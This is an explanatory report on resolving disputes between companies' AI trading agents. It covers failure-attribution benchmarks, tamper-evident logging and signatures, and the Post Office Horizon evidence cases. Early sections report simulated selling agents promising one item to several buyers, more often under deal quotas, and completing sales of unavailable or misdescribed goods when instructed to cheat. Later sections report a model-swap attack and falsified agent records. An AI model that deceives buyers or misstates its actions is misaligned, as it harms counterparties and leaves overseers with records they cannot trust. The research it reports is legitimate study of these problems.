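Outright lies about the goods were rare. Agents more often promised the same item to two buyers, as a GPT-5.5 agent did with a tablet. All the logs in such a case can be accurate. Each buyer has a valid acceptance, and the seller owes two tablets but has one, so a judge only has to decide what the disappointed buyer should receive. The simulator made this error easier to make because it did not reserve an item once the seller had accepted an offer.

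When Wang and colleagues told the tested agents to complete a set number of deals by a deadline, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break the rules. A buyer in a real dispute would therefore want to see the instructions given to the selling agent as well as its messages.

Matching records can be weaker evidence here than in the US audit trail for shares, because the buyer's and seller's agents could both confirm a sale before the goods had arrived, or when the seller had nothing to send. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4 per cent of the tested sellers' deals ended as completed sales of items that were unavailable or worse than described. When the researchers told the agents to cheat, that share rose to 33.4 per cent, but the share of all deals that the platform recorded as complete fell only from 86 to 83 per cent.

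Wang and colleagues did not simulate what human buyers do when they open the parcel, or how anyone resolves their complaints.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

If software could reliably name the agent at fault, it could settle small disputes cheaply. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a test of this ability called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of agent teams that tried to answer a question, such as one that needed web research, and got it wrong. An AI model has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

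Three experts produced the correct answers. They divided up the logs, chose an agent and a step for each, and marked the cases they were unsure about, which made up between 15 and 30 per cent of each expert's share. They discussed those cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. It took them about 84 hours. The answers are therefore agreed opinions about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An AI judge similarly estimates from the log whether correcting a step would have saved the task, according to *Who Broke the System?* (2026).

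Several mistakes in one log may pass this test. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats choosing the earliest one as a convention of the benchmark. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different convention for TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failures. They look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it, they hold the later agent responsible.

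The choice of convention could decide the valve dispute. Suppose the buyer's agent answers "Agreed, please proceed" to the message with two prices, and a second agent that checks the buyer's orders before they go out misses the problem. Under the rule in Who&When, the seller's agent caused the failure with its ambiguous quote, but under the rule in TraceElephant, the buyer's checking agent caused it. Neither rule comes from contract law.

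### What the accuracy figures mean for a claim

In the original test, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. Models have improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The table includes Claude Opus 5, which named the right agent most often of the five.

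| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025, best methods with GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026, Claude Opus 5, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, 2026, Claude Opus 5, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full logs, with reruns of suspect steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

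The model got 23 of 28 long logs right, a score of 82 per cent, which looks good enough to meet the civil standard of proof. With so few logs, though, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 92 per cent.

The score for steps is a bigger problem. Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 logs but found the right step in only 10. A model that finds the right step in this test also names the right agent, so in 13 logs Opus 5 blamed the right agent for the wrong act. A judge who relied on it would often reach the right result for a reason that the losing company could show to be false.

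These tests also concern tasks that everyone agrees have failed, and the judge often has the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, accuracy on full logs fell from 65.9 to 59.1 per cent for identifying the agent responsible and from 30.3 to 26.1 per cent for identifying the step. In the valve dispute, nobody can supply the correct answer because the companies disagree about what the correct order was. There may also be no failure at all. The Haiku agent that sold the bicycle for $38 might have got a higher price, but it still made a valid contract.

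Accuracy may well rise further. Zheng and colleagues found that small models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. When they asked one model directly, it found the right step in at most 14 per cent of short logs, but a simple classifier using the model's internal activity found it in 48 per cent. However, the classifier doesn't explain its choice, and a company that has just lost $340,000 would want an explanation.

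For a $12 sale, a quick decision that is usually right may be better than a hearing that costs more than the goods, provided the loser can ask a person to review it, but relying on such a decision would be reckless for the valves. The tools may be more useful for finding patterns across many logs. Zhang and colleagues report that all their methods correctly identified which agent in one team made decisive errors most often, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. A trading platform with thousands of complaints could use the same approach to find a faulty agent and suspend it.

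### One log or two

All these attribution tests start from a single log with every agent's steps in order, which is realistic when one company runs the whole team. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish this situation from two others, in which several organisations share a platform with agreed rules or their agents meet on the open internet. They warn that in those settings failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

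At the start of a dispute, neither company has the other agent's instructions or private documents. Chen and colleagues tested a similar situation by removing from the log everything the agents had received. Accuracy in identifying the agent at fault fell from 66 to 56 per cent, and accuracy in identifying the step where it went wrong fell from 30 to 19 per cent. They also estimate that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably assign blame from the agents' outputs alone. They think the most important thing missing from such logs is the information each agent had when it acted, and that adding the agents' written reasoning does not make up for its absence.

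A real dispute would probably be harder than these tests. Chen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from every log, but a company in a lawsuit has a motive to hand over whatever helps its case. The test logs also never contradict each other, because each comes from one system. The markets likewise had a single record of every message, held by Slack or the simulator. Some of the records Shekkizhar and colleagues studied did conflict. Even if a court made both valve companies hand over everything and the two logs agreed, the results on full logs suggest that a model would still blame the wrong agent about a third of the time.

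## When two agents' logs conflict: what signatures, receipts and shared records can prove

Software that uses a log to find the agent at fault treats the log as accurate. In the valve dispute, the two logs show different orders, and either company could have edited its own. Several techniques, most of them decades old, make records harder to falsify. Each rules out some explanations for the mismatch, but not all.

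### Plain logs and hash chains

A plain log is a file to which software adds a line for each event. The company that keeps it can edit it without anyone noticing, so the log is about as reliable as the company's own word.

A hash chain exposes some of these edits. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes, and each entry in a hash chain includes the hash of the previous one. Suppose the seller's log has 500 entries and the valve order is entry 200. If an employee changes the quantity, the hash of entry 200 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 201. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 201, and so on, so the employee has to redo all 300 later entries. A computer can do that in a fraction of a second, so the chain protects against its owner only if someone else already has a later hash. If the seller emailed the hash of entry 500 to the buyer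 on Friday, an edit on Monday would give entry 500 a hash that doesn't match the buyer's copy.

A hash chain protects false entries from later changes just as it protects true ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with aider, a program that runs AI models on coding tasks and records what the models do. They added a hash chain to the record and made aider falsify the record in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check every time, because the entries were already false when aider recorded them and nothing changed afterward.

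Messages can also be left out of logs by accident. SWE-agent, another coding program, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. For example, when a reply from the model contained several actions, the program rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. If the valve seller's agent ran on software with a similar fault, a request to cut the order could be missing from a log that looked complete.

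Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked three AI models and a panel of people to spot the changes. The model that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. The people, deciding by majority of three, flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent. Checking against a second record worked much better. On another set of runs, the researchers compared each record with their test system's ledger of messages between the program and the model, which caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. However, these were coding tasks and the researchers controlled the ledger, whereas two companies would first have to agree on who keeps it.

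### Digital signatures

A digital signature ties a text to whoever holds a particular secret key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. The check fails if even one character of the text has changed. If the seller has a message reading "accept 10,000 valves at $38" that passes the check with the buyer's public key, the seller cannot have written it or altered the quantity. A hash would not prove this, because anyone can compute one.

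A company achieves much less by signing its own log, because it can sign false entries as easily as true ones. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign the record of what its own agents did, but they note that this commits the company to the record without proving that the actions happened. The commitment is still useful, because a company that has handed over a signed log cannot later produce a different version without contradicting itself.

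A signature also does not show what software used the key. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated attacks on agents that worked across organisations. One attack replaced an agent's model but kept its key and certificate, so the identity checks passed. With no further checks, the system never stopped this attack. When it also compared the running model with an approved one, it stopped every attempt. The comparison ran inside a single program, so the result does not show that a company could rely on a trading partner's report about the partner's software.

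A signature also doesn't prove that an agent had authority to place an order, as Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*. The valve buyer's agent could put a valid signature on an order far above its $50,000 limit. Payment mandates are meant to provide proof of authority for card purchases.

A thief who copies a secret key can produce signatures identical to the owner's. Suppose a thief copies the buyer's key on Monday, and the buyer finds out on Wednesday and announces that the key is no longer valid. On Thursday the thief signs an order and dates it Tuesday. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) suggests relying on the time at which an independent log received the signed record, which the thief cannot backdate. The log would show that Thursday's order arrived after the buyer's announcement. An order the thief signed and logged on Tuesday would still appear valid,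 and who bears the loss would depend on the rules on attribution. Companies should also keep a dated history of their keys, since a dispute may arise long after they have replaced the key that signed an order.

### Receipts from the counterparty

The buyer's signature shows that a message came from the holder of the buyer's key, but not that the seller received it. A receipt is the recipient's signed statement that it received or accepted a particular message. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* requires a receipt before anyone may claim that a message was received, and does not allow a reviewer to infer this from a network acknowledgement or a log entry.

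Receipts would have helped in the version of the valve dispute where the proposal to cut the order gets lost. The buyer's agent would have noticed that no receipt had arrived and could have sent the proposal again. With a receipt, the buyer could prove that the seller's system had the proposal before the seller shipped the order.

The wording of a receipt affects what it can prove. In the paper's design, a receipt shows that the receiver admitted the message for processing, not that anyone understood it or acted on it. "Received your offer of 10,000 at $38" therefore does not prove a contract. "Accepted", followed by the hash of the complete offer, is much better evidence because it ties the acceptance to one version of the offer.

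A signed receipt is strong evidence that a message arrived, because it comes from the party with a motive to deny receiving it. A missing receipt proves little, since the message may have been lost or the recipient may have chosen not to sign.

### Merkle trees

A company with a million records can use a Merkle tree to prove efficiently that one of them existed on a certain date. The tree combines the hashes of all the records, two at a time, until only one hash, called the root, remains. The company deposits the root with a third party.

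The table shows a tree for four records, with two-digit hashes in place of real ones. Two hashes are combined by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

| Item | Hash | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 23 | From the text |
| Counteroffer | 61 | From the text |
| Acceptance | 48 | From the text |
| Receipt | 35 | From the text |
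| Offer and counteroffer | 96 | 3 × 23 + 7 × 61 = 496 |
| Acceptance and receipt | 89 | 3 × 48 + 7 × 35 = 389 |
| Root | 11 | 3 × 96 + 7 × 89 = 911 |

To prove that the acceptance was in the tree, the seller gives a judge the text of the acceptance and two hashes, 35 and 96. The judge computes 48 from the text, combines it with 35 to get 89, and combines 89 with 96 to get 11, which matches the lodged root. If somebody had altered the acceptance so that its hash became 72, the same steps would give 61 and then 15 instead of 11.

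Proving one record among four takes two extra hashes, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more. A million records is about 20 doublings, so the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. Prototypes fit this pattern. Srivastava reports proofs of 320 bytes for 1,000 events and 512 bytes for 50,000, and *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports 448 bytes for 10,000.

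The judge never sees the other records, so the seller can prove one sale without revealing its other customers' prices. However, somebody who had the hash of a valve order and knew the record's format could work out the order's contents by trying every quantity up to 20,000 at every price from $30 to $50. An ordinary computer could quickly test all of these combinations, about 40 million in total. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

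A third party must hold the root because, as Zhang acknowledges, someone with full control of the machine could change the stored records and rebuild the tree. They could not change a root that someone else already has. A lodged root shows that the records existed by the time it was lodged, but not exactly when they were created.

It also does not show that the tree includes every record, because a message the seller left out would never affect the root. Numbering the messages helps, since a log with the buyer's messages 1 to 6 and 8 is clearly missing message 7. But if the missing message was the last one, as the lost proposal was, the numbering has no gap.

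### Why somebody has to sign last

Each valve company is safest with the other's signature on the order, but neither has much reason to sign first. A seller that had the buyer's signature but hadn't signed itself could enforce the order if the market price of valves fell and deny it if the price rose. Cryptographers call this the fair-exchange problem, where each party should get the other's signature or neither should. Two parties cannot guarantee that outcome on their own.

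The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose a procedure with six messages guaranteed fairness, and the seller's agent sends the sixth. Before sending it, the seller's agent must already have the buyer's signature, because the buyer's agent has no more messages to send. If the seller's agent stopped there, the buyer's agent would have to have the seller's signature already, because the procedure is fair even when one side stops. The sixth message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning removes the fifth message, then the fourth, and so on, until each company has the other's signature before anyone has sent anything, which is impossible.

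Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi published an early proof for signed contracts in 1980, and Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved a more general version in 1999. The two sides can reduce the risk by releasing their signatures a small piece at a time, but one will always be a piece ahead.

A trusted third party can solve the problem by collecting both agents' signatures before passing either on. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) calls this foolproof but extremely costly, because the third party takes part in every exchange. The alternative is to involve the third party only when something goes wrong. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) credits this idea to N. Asokan and colleagues, and Asokan, Victor Shoup and Michael Waidner published a version for digital signatures in 2000.

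In a version with four messages, each agent first sends its signature in encrypted form. Only the third party can decrypt it, but the other agent can check that it contains the right signature. The agents then send their ordinary signatures, the seller's first. If the buyer's agent never sends its encrypted signature, the seller's agent asks the third party to cancel. If either agent stops later, the other sends the third party its own signature and the encrypted one it received. The third party decrypts the encrypted signature for that agent and forwards the ordinary one to the agent that stopped. The third party has to keep a record of every request, because it must refuse to complete an exchange it has already cancelled. According to *Your Trust, Your Terms* (2024), any such scheme needs at least three messages if there is no limit on how long messages may take.

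Companies that know each other may not need this much protection. *Proxy Re-encryption based Fair Trade Protocol for Digital Goods Transactions* (2023) distinguishes strong fairness, where neither side can ever gain an advantage, from weak fairness, where somebody can identify and penalise the cheat afterwards. A valve maker that wants to stay on a trading platform has a good reason not to withhold signatures, unlike a stranger who plans to disappear.

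A missing reply is a problem even between honest parties. In Eberhardt and Habiba's example, an airline's payment system sets aside 72,000 dirhams before the airline's agent accepts a hotel's offer of 120 rooms. If the deadline passes without a reply, the hotel may have sent a confirmation that has not arrived yet, so the airline keeps the money reserved until it has either a confirmation or a signed refusal. When the researchers changed this rule in a computer model so that the airline released the money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could end up with no money reserved for it. Under the original rule, however, a hotel that never answers ties up the money indefinitely. A third party that could cancel would be most useful in this situation, but their design does not include one.

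### One claim under five states of evidence

Anyone weighing conflicting records needs a rule for deciding when the records are good enough. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets out such a rule and applies it to a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". An auditor could not check that claim as worded, so the paper narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the narrower claim, each email must fall within a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand, and the permission must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

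The paper also specifies the records in advance. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records permissions, and a mail gateway records deliveries. The auditor finds the claim contradicted if the records show that even one email was sent without permission, and supported only if they cover every email and show that each had permission. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

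| Evidence the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings, but no record of emails | Claim undecidable |
| Three logs that agree on one email, approved at 10:02:11 and delivered at 10:02:15 | That email complied, but the auditor must still check the others |
| A confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no permission in a complete server log | Claim contradicted |
| An email with no permission in any surviving record, and a server log lost for that hour | Undecidable for that email |
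| A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The lost server log shows why the rule needs a third verdict. The surviving records would be the same whether or not a person approved that email. The paper proves that no method reading only those records can always give the right answer. It also proves that if a firm could have left a violation out of its own logs, those logs alone can never support a claim like this, however well the firm signs them.

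The paper's example is hypothetical, and the paper does not test the method. Two of the method's assumptions fit the valve dispute badly. The proofs assume that a firm may omit an action from its log but never invents one, whereas each valve company may suspect the other of inventing an order. The method also requires certainty, while a civil court decides which version is more likely, so a court can rule on a claim that the auditor finds undecidable.

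### The valve dispute under four states of evidence

The valve dispute depends on whether the buyer's agent accepted 10,000 valves at $38 and whether a later agreement replaced that one. Either company might invent entries, so a record should count as proof only if the party relying on it could not have produced it alone.

| Evidence | Verdict on the claim | Seller's lawsuit for $380,000 |
|---|---|---|
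| Both logs unsigned | Undecidable | Probably fails |
| Seller's log signed by the seller | Undecidable | Somewhat stronger if the seller signed before the dispute |
| Order for 10,000 signed by both | Supported, if nothing suggests a later change | Probably succeeds |
| Platform's log lost, both companies' logs unsigned | Undecidable | Probably fails |

If neither log is signed, every explanation for the mismatch remains possible. A court would look at evidence that is harder to fake, such as the buyer's earlier orders or whether the seller booked extra freight on the afternoon of the deal. This evidence could make one version more likely without ruling out the other. If it favors neither version, the seller loses because it has the burden of proof, though it might still recover $40,000, since the buyer's own log records an order for 1,000 valves.

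A signature on the seller's log proves almost nothing if the seller added it after the dispute began. If the seller instead signed its log every evening and lodged the hash with an outside firm, nobody at the seller could have changed the quantity undetected after the buyer refused to pay. A court could reasonably trust that log more than one the seller could edit at any time, though the seller's agent may still have entered the wrong quantity in the first place.

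An order signed by both sides settles much more. If it states 10,000 valves, $38 each and $380,000 in total, the buyer's log is wrong or out of date. The buyer could still argue that someone stole its key, that its agent had no authority, that the seller should have noticed a mistake, or that the agents later agreed on a smaller order. To prove the smaller order, it would need the seller's signature on that too. But if both sides signed an exchange in which the seller quoted two prices and the buyer's agent answered "Agreed, please proceed", the signatures prove what the agents wrote but not what quantity they agreed on.

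In the last case, the agents traded through a platform that stored every message, but the platform has lost its log for that day. A complete log with no acceptance of 10,000 valves would contradict the seller's claim, but a missing log does not show that the acceptance never existed. A court might hold the loss against the seller if the seller ran the platform, but it has little reason to hold it against either company if an independent firm did. In US federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them.

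If the seller had saved the signed acceptance, the hashes that connect it to the platform's root, and a copy of the root from someone outside the platform on the day of the deal, it could prove its case without the platform's log.

### Three designs for records across companies

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability* proposes saving this kind of evidence for every message. Each bundle contains the message, the sender's signature and proof that the message was in a log. The parties can also require a receipt, proof of authority and the signature of a witness that saw the log's root. A reviewer can check the bundle years later without contacting either company. The researchers generated 1,200 valid bundles from 300 simulated healthcare cases, and their software rejected all 17 defective bundles they tried. In a separate test, they replaced the medical result cited in an insurance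 claim with an earlier, genuine result from the same case, and the software rejected that too. The same check would catch an approval for 1,000 valves attached to an order for 10,000.

The parties have to agree in advance on what a bundle must contain. In the prototype, receipts are optional by default, so a bundle can pass without proof that the other side received the message.

In Figuera's design, called Sello, the service that an agent contacts signs the receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, and each receipt was 467 bytes. Checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. Figuera ran these tests on one laptop with a simulated log, so the times exclude network delays.

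Sello is meant to protect owners from their own agents and from the firms that run them, and it relies on the service as an independent witness. In the valve dispute, though, the service is the seller. A receipt from the seller for 1,000 valves would be excellent evidence for the buyer, but a receipt for 10,000 would be only the seller's word. The seller could also decline to issue a receipt. Figuera says that services have no inherent reason to take part and that none had adopted the system.

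Eberhardt and Habiba started with the idea of a shared record of whole negotiations that every participant could consult. In their example, an airline needs 300 rooms and negotiates with three competing hotels. No hotel may see the others' prices or learn how many rooms the airline still needs. Each hotel can therefore read only its own exchange with the airline, which it would also have if the two had simply signed their messages. Only the airline can read all three exchanges. A shared record might still help the airline's auditors, but the researchers have not measured any benefit and have built only the messaging part of the system.

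Signed two-party records seem the best choice for the valve companies. A buyer that asks three valve makers for quotes has the same reasons for secrecy as the airline, and a dispute with one maker rarely depends on what the others offered.

### Who keeps the shared record, and at what price

Some outsider still has to hold the roots, and each candidate has drawbacks. A public blockchain does not depend on one company, but it charges for every entry. Srivastava suggests recording a root every 60 seconds, or 1,440 a day. Longer intervals cost less but date events less precisely. Within each batch, Srivastava's method sorts a deal's events by the participants' own timestamps. If the seller withdraws an offer and the buyer accepts it within the same minute, the order of the withdrawal and the acceptance could depend on two clocks that disagree.

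A commercial log operator could leave out receipts. Figuera describes an operator that returns ten when twenty exist, and all ten pass every check. Owners can guard against this by downloading the whole log or using several operators, but both cost more. Even with encryption, the entries in Sello's log reveal which service signed them, so a rival could count a valve maker's receipts and estimate how busy it was.

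A witness that is independent of the log's operator and signs each root makes it harder for the operator to show different versions of the log to different people. In the prototype for evidence bundles, the same process ran both the log and the witness, which is fine for a test. In real use, the witness should be an organisation that neither company nor the log operator controls.

For two companies that trade regularly, the cheapest protection is probably an order form, signed by both sides, that states the quantity, unit price and total and names any earlier order it replaces, with each company keeping a copy. In the valve case, the second agent would have found the mismatch when it checked the form before signing, and the seller would not have shipped 10,000 valves. An outside log is more useful between strangers, or when an agent makes so many small purchases that nobody will look at the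 records for months.

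## Machine records in court: the Post Office Horizon cases and agents' reasoning logs

Companies with no jointly signed order will have to ask a court to rely on their own computer records. For years, English courts accepted figures from Horizon, the Post Office's own accounting system, over the word of the people who ran the branches. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 of these people of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, on evidence from a faulty computer.

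AI agents also produce reasoning logs, which Horizon did not. These logs may leave out what drove an agent's action, even though they look like the best evidence of what each side meant in a dispute over an ambiguous deal.

### How a shortfall became a conviction

Subpostmasters ran local Post Office branches under contract, often alongside a shop of their own. Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu operated for the Post Office, recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash. Every four or five weeks the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and compared the result with Horizon's figures. If the count was lower, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference.

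A shortfall could result from theft, a mistake at the counter, or an error in Horizon's own calculations. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, describes a discrepancy of £6,343.07 in May 2000 that doubled to £12,686.14 for no apparent reason. A subpostmaster facing such a figure could deny taking the money but had little other evidence to offer a court.

English law once required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been operating properly before they used its output, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, asked whether to replace this rule with a presumption that computers were working properly. Computer Weekly reported that the Post Office's criminal lawyers supported the change and called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed section 69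 in 1999, and the repeal took effect the next year, as Horizon was reaching the branches. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, explains that the repeal brought back an older common-law presumption that mechanical instruments were in order at the relevant time.

The presumption that a computer was operating correctly holds only "unless there is evidence to the contrary", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In the Horizon cases, that evidence was in the files of the Post Office and Fujitsu, and the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office did not tell defendants about faults that a subpostmaster would not have noticed. Defendants had to name a fault to ask for the right documents, but few could do so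 without already having those documents. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* concludes that they had no means of giving the court evidence that could rebut the presumption. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* adds that the difficulty is greatest when a large institution runs the system.

Green thinks the cases might well have gone differently under section 69, but there are reasons to doubt this. Prosecutors could satisfy that section quite easily, and in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. Branches also used an earlier Post Office accounting program, Capture, while section 69 was still in force. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for many years, told Parliament that Capture was faulty too, and in March 2026 the first appeal over a Capture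 conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal. He also described June Tooby, a subpostmistress who told a judge that Capture was wrong and explained why, but the judge would not listen, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026). A duty to prove that a computer works achieves little if a routine statement from an employee is enough, so some lawyers blame the failure to disclose documents more than the presumption.

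### The 2019 judgment

The facts came out in a civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters, who could afford lawyers and an IT expert because they sued together. The two sides' experts drew up a table of 29 alleged bugs. By the end of the trial, the Post Office accepted that 21 existed. Mr Justice Fraser found that 22 had had a lasting effect on branch accounts. He concluded that the version of Horizon in use from 2000 to 2010 was "not remotely robust".

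The experts agreed that Horizon was relatively robust by 2019, but Fraser refused to give one answer for the system's whole life. The same problem will arise with AI agents, because companies often change the underlying model. If the valve seller's agent made its deal in March on one model and moved to another in June, tests of the new model in September would be weak evidence of how the agent handled the disputed order.

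The Post Office also argued that the doubled discrepancies were separate incidents with different causes. Fraser thought this hardly mattered, since each made the accounts wrong. Doubling was still happening in 2018, when staff reported three cases in one week. In one, Horizon recorded a £6,219.81 delivery of foreign currency to the Aylesbury branch as £12,439.62. Someone noticed the error because there was another figure to compare it with, which most accused subpostmasters did not have.

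Fujitsu's support staff also had remote access to the system. They were supposed to receive a powerful permission called APPSUP only temporarily, for emergencies, and with the security team's approval, but all of them had it until a change in about 2012. The experts agreed that anyone with this permission could do whatever they wanted in the system, which could include altering branch accounts. According to an internal note from 2011, it was a security breach if anyone could write to the branch database without leaving an audit record. According to another entry, the customer, the Post Office, did not know about the problem.

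Disclosure was incomplete even in this well-funded case. Fujitsu kept a file for each known error but handed over thousands of these files in September 2019, after the trial had ended, so neither expert studied them. A company that disputes an entry in an agent's log should therefore also ask for the list of known faults, the names of everyone who could edit the log, and the record of their edits. The agent's software supplier may hold all three.

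Courts began to overturn convictions after the judgment, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

### Reform in 2026

The presumption is still in force. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on it from January to April 2025. Ministers in the last two governments gave much the same reason for caution, which was that almost every prosecution uses computer evidence, so a duty to prove its reliability could delay them all. Baroness Kidron replied that the wide use of computer evidence makes it more important to be able to question it.

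In February 2026, according to Hansard, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have required prosecutors to demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. Her more practical revision a month later would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This answers much of the concern about delay, since nobody would have to call an engineer to prove that an undisputed text message was genuine.

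She withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot understood that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, and he complained that this would leave the presumption in place. He also read out comparisons with other countries from a letter from the minister, which Westminster Brief reproduces. In France a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, in Germany systems have to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. The bill became law on 8 May 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026).

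A dispute about valves would be a civil case, so new criminal rules would not apply to it. Arbuthnot asked the minister to look at the civil rules too. In the same debate, according to Hansard, Kidron asked how people can challenge a computer's evidence without proper access to the system it came from. Her question applies to both civil and criminal cases.

### What American courts require

US federal courts instead require the party offering a record to show that it is genuine, but Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the record is what that party claims. For a computer record, a witness can describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead. A certificate from a Fujitsu engineer might well have got Horizon's figures into an American court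 too. The defendant could still have argued that the figures were wrong, but would have needed the same documents to prove it.

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses whether to abolish the part of Rule 901 about computer systems, which critics say confuses authenticity with reliability. An authentic record can easily be unreliable. If the valve seller's agent misread an order and recorded 10,000, its log is authentic because it is that agent's log, but it is wrong.

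The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules has tried to address reliability separately, in a proposed Rule 707. It would apply when a party offers AI output in place of expert testimony. The latest draft, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, a party could rely on other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. The draft would cover software that reads two agents' logs and identifies the one at fault. The best methods in the TraceElephant tests blamed the wrong agent about a third of the time, so courts seem unlikely to admit such evidence.

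The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve to address fabricated evidence. The table shows how the English presumption and the American rules would apply to the valve seller's log.

| Rule | What a party has to show | Effect on the seller's log |
|---|---|---|
| English presumption | The buyer has to produce evidence that the seller's computer was wrong | The court assumes the computer was working until the buyer does so |
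| US Rule 901 | The seller has to produce some evidence that the log is genuine | An employee's description of the system may be enough |
| US Rule 902(13) | The seller has to supply a qualified person's certificate | The certificate replaces the witness, but the buyer can still say the log is wrong |
| Draft Rule 707 | The party offering expert-like AI output has to prove it reliable | Probably none, since an order entry is not an expert opinion |
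| Draft Rule 901(c) | The buyer has to produce evidence of fabrication by generative AI | The seller then has to prove that the log is more likely genuine than not |

Neither draft is close to becoming law. The committee declined to advance Rule 707 in May 2026 after mixed public comments, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee's parent body agreed in June to more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes plans for an October symposium on whether either rule is needed. The case for waiting is fairly good for fabricated evidence, because only fifteen respondents in a survey of federal judges said they had dealt with a suspected deepfake.

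### When both sides bring a computer record

If both valve companies rely on the English presumption, it helps neither of them much. Each log is evidence against the other, so the court has no reason to assume that either is right, and the seller has to prove its claim in the ordinary way. The presumption matters most when only one side has a record. A small workshop that orders valves through the seller's own app may have no log, which would put it in much the same position as a subpostmaster.

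The presumption also does not suit language models well, because it assumes that an instrument in working order gives the right reading. That is reasonable for a speedometer, but a language model can write 10,000 when the figure in the messages is 1,000, even if nothing in its hardware or software has broken. Proof that the seller's agent was operating normally at the time therefore does not establish that it recorded the right quantity.

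General accuracy figures can also mislead a judge because they cover all orders, while the only orders that reach a court are those where the logs disagree. Suppose the buyer's agent misrecords one order in 10,000 and the seller's agent misrecords one in 1,000. Both are right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, and either company could find an expert to call its system very reliable. But if a recording error by one agent explains the disagreement, and the two agents' errors are independent, the chance that the seller's log is wrong is about 91 per cent. If both agents had the same error rate, the chance would be 50 per cent, however low that rate was.

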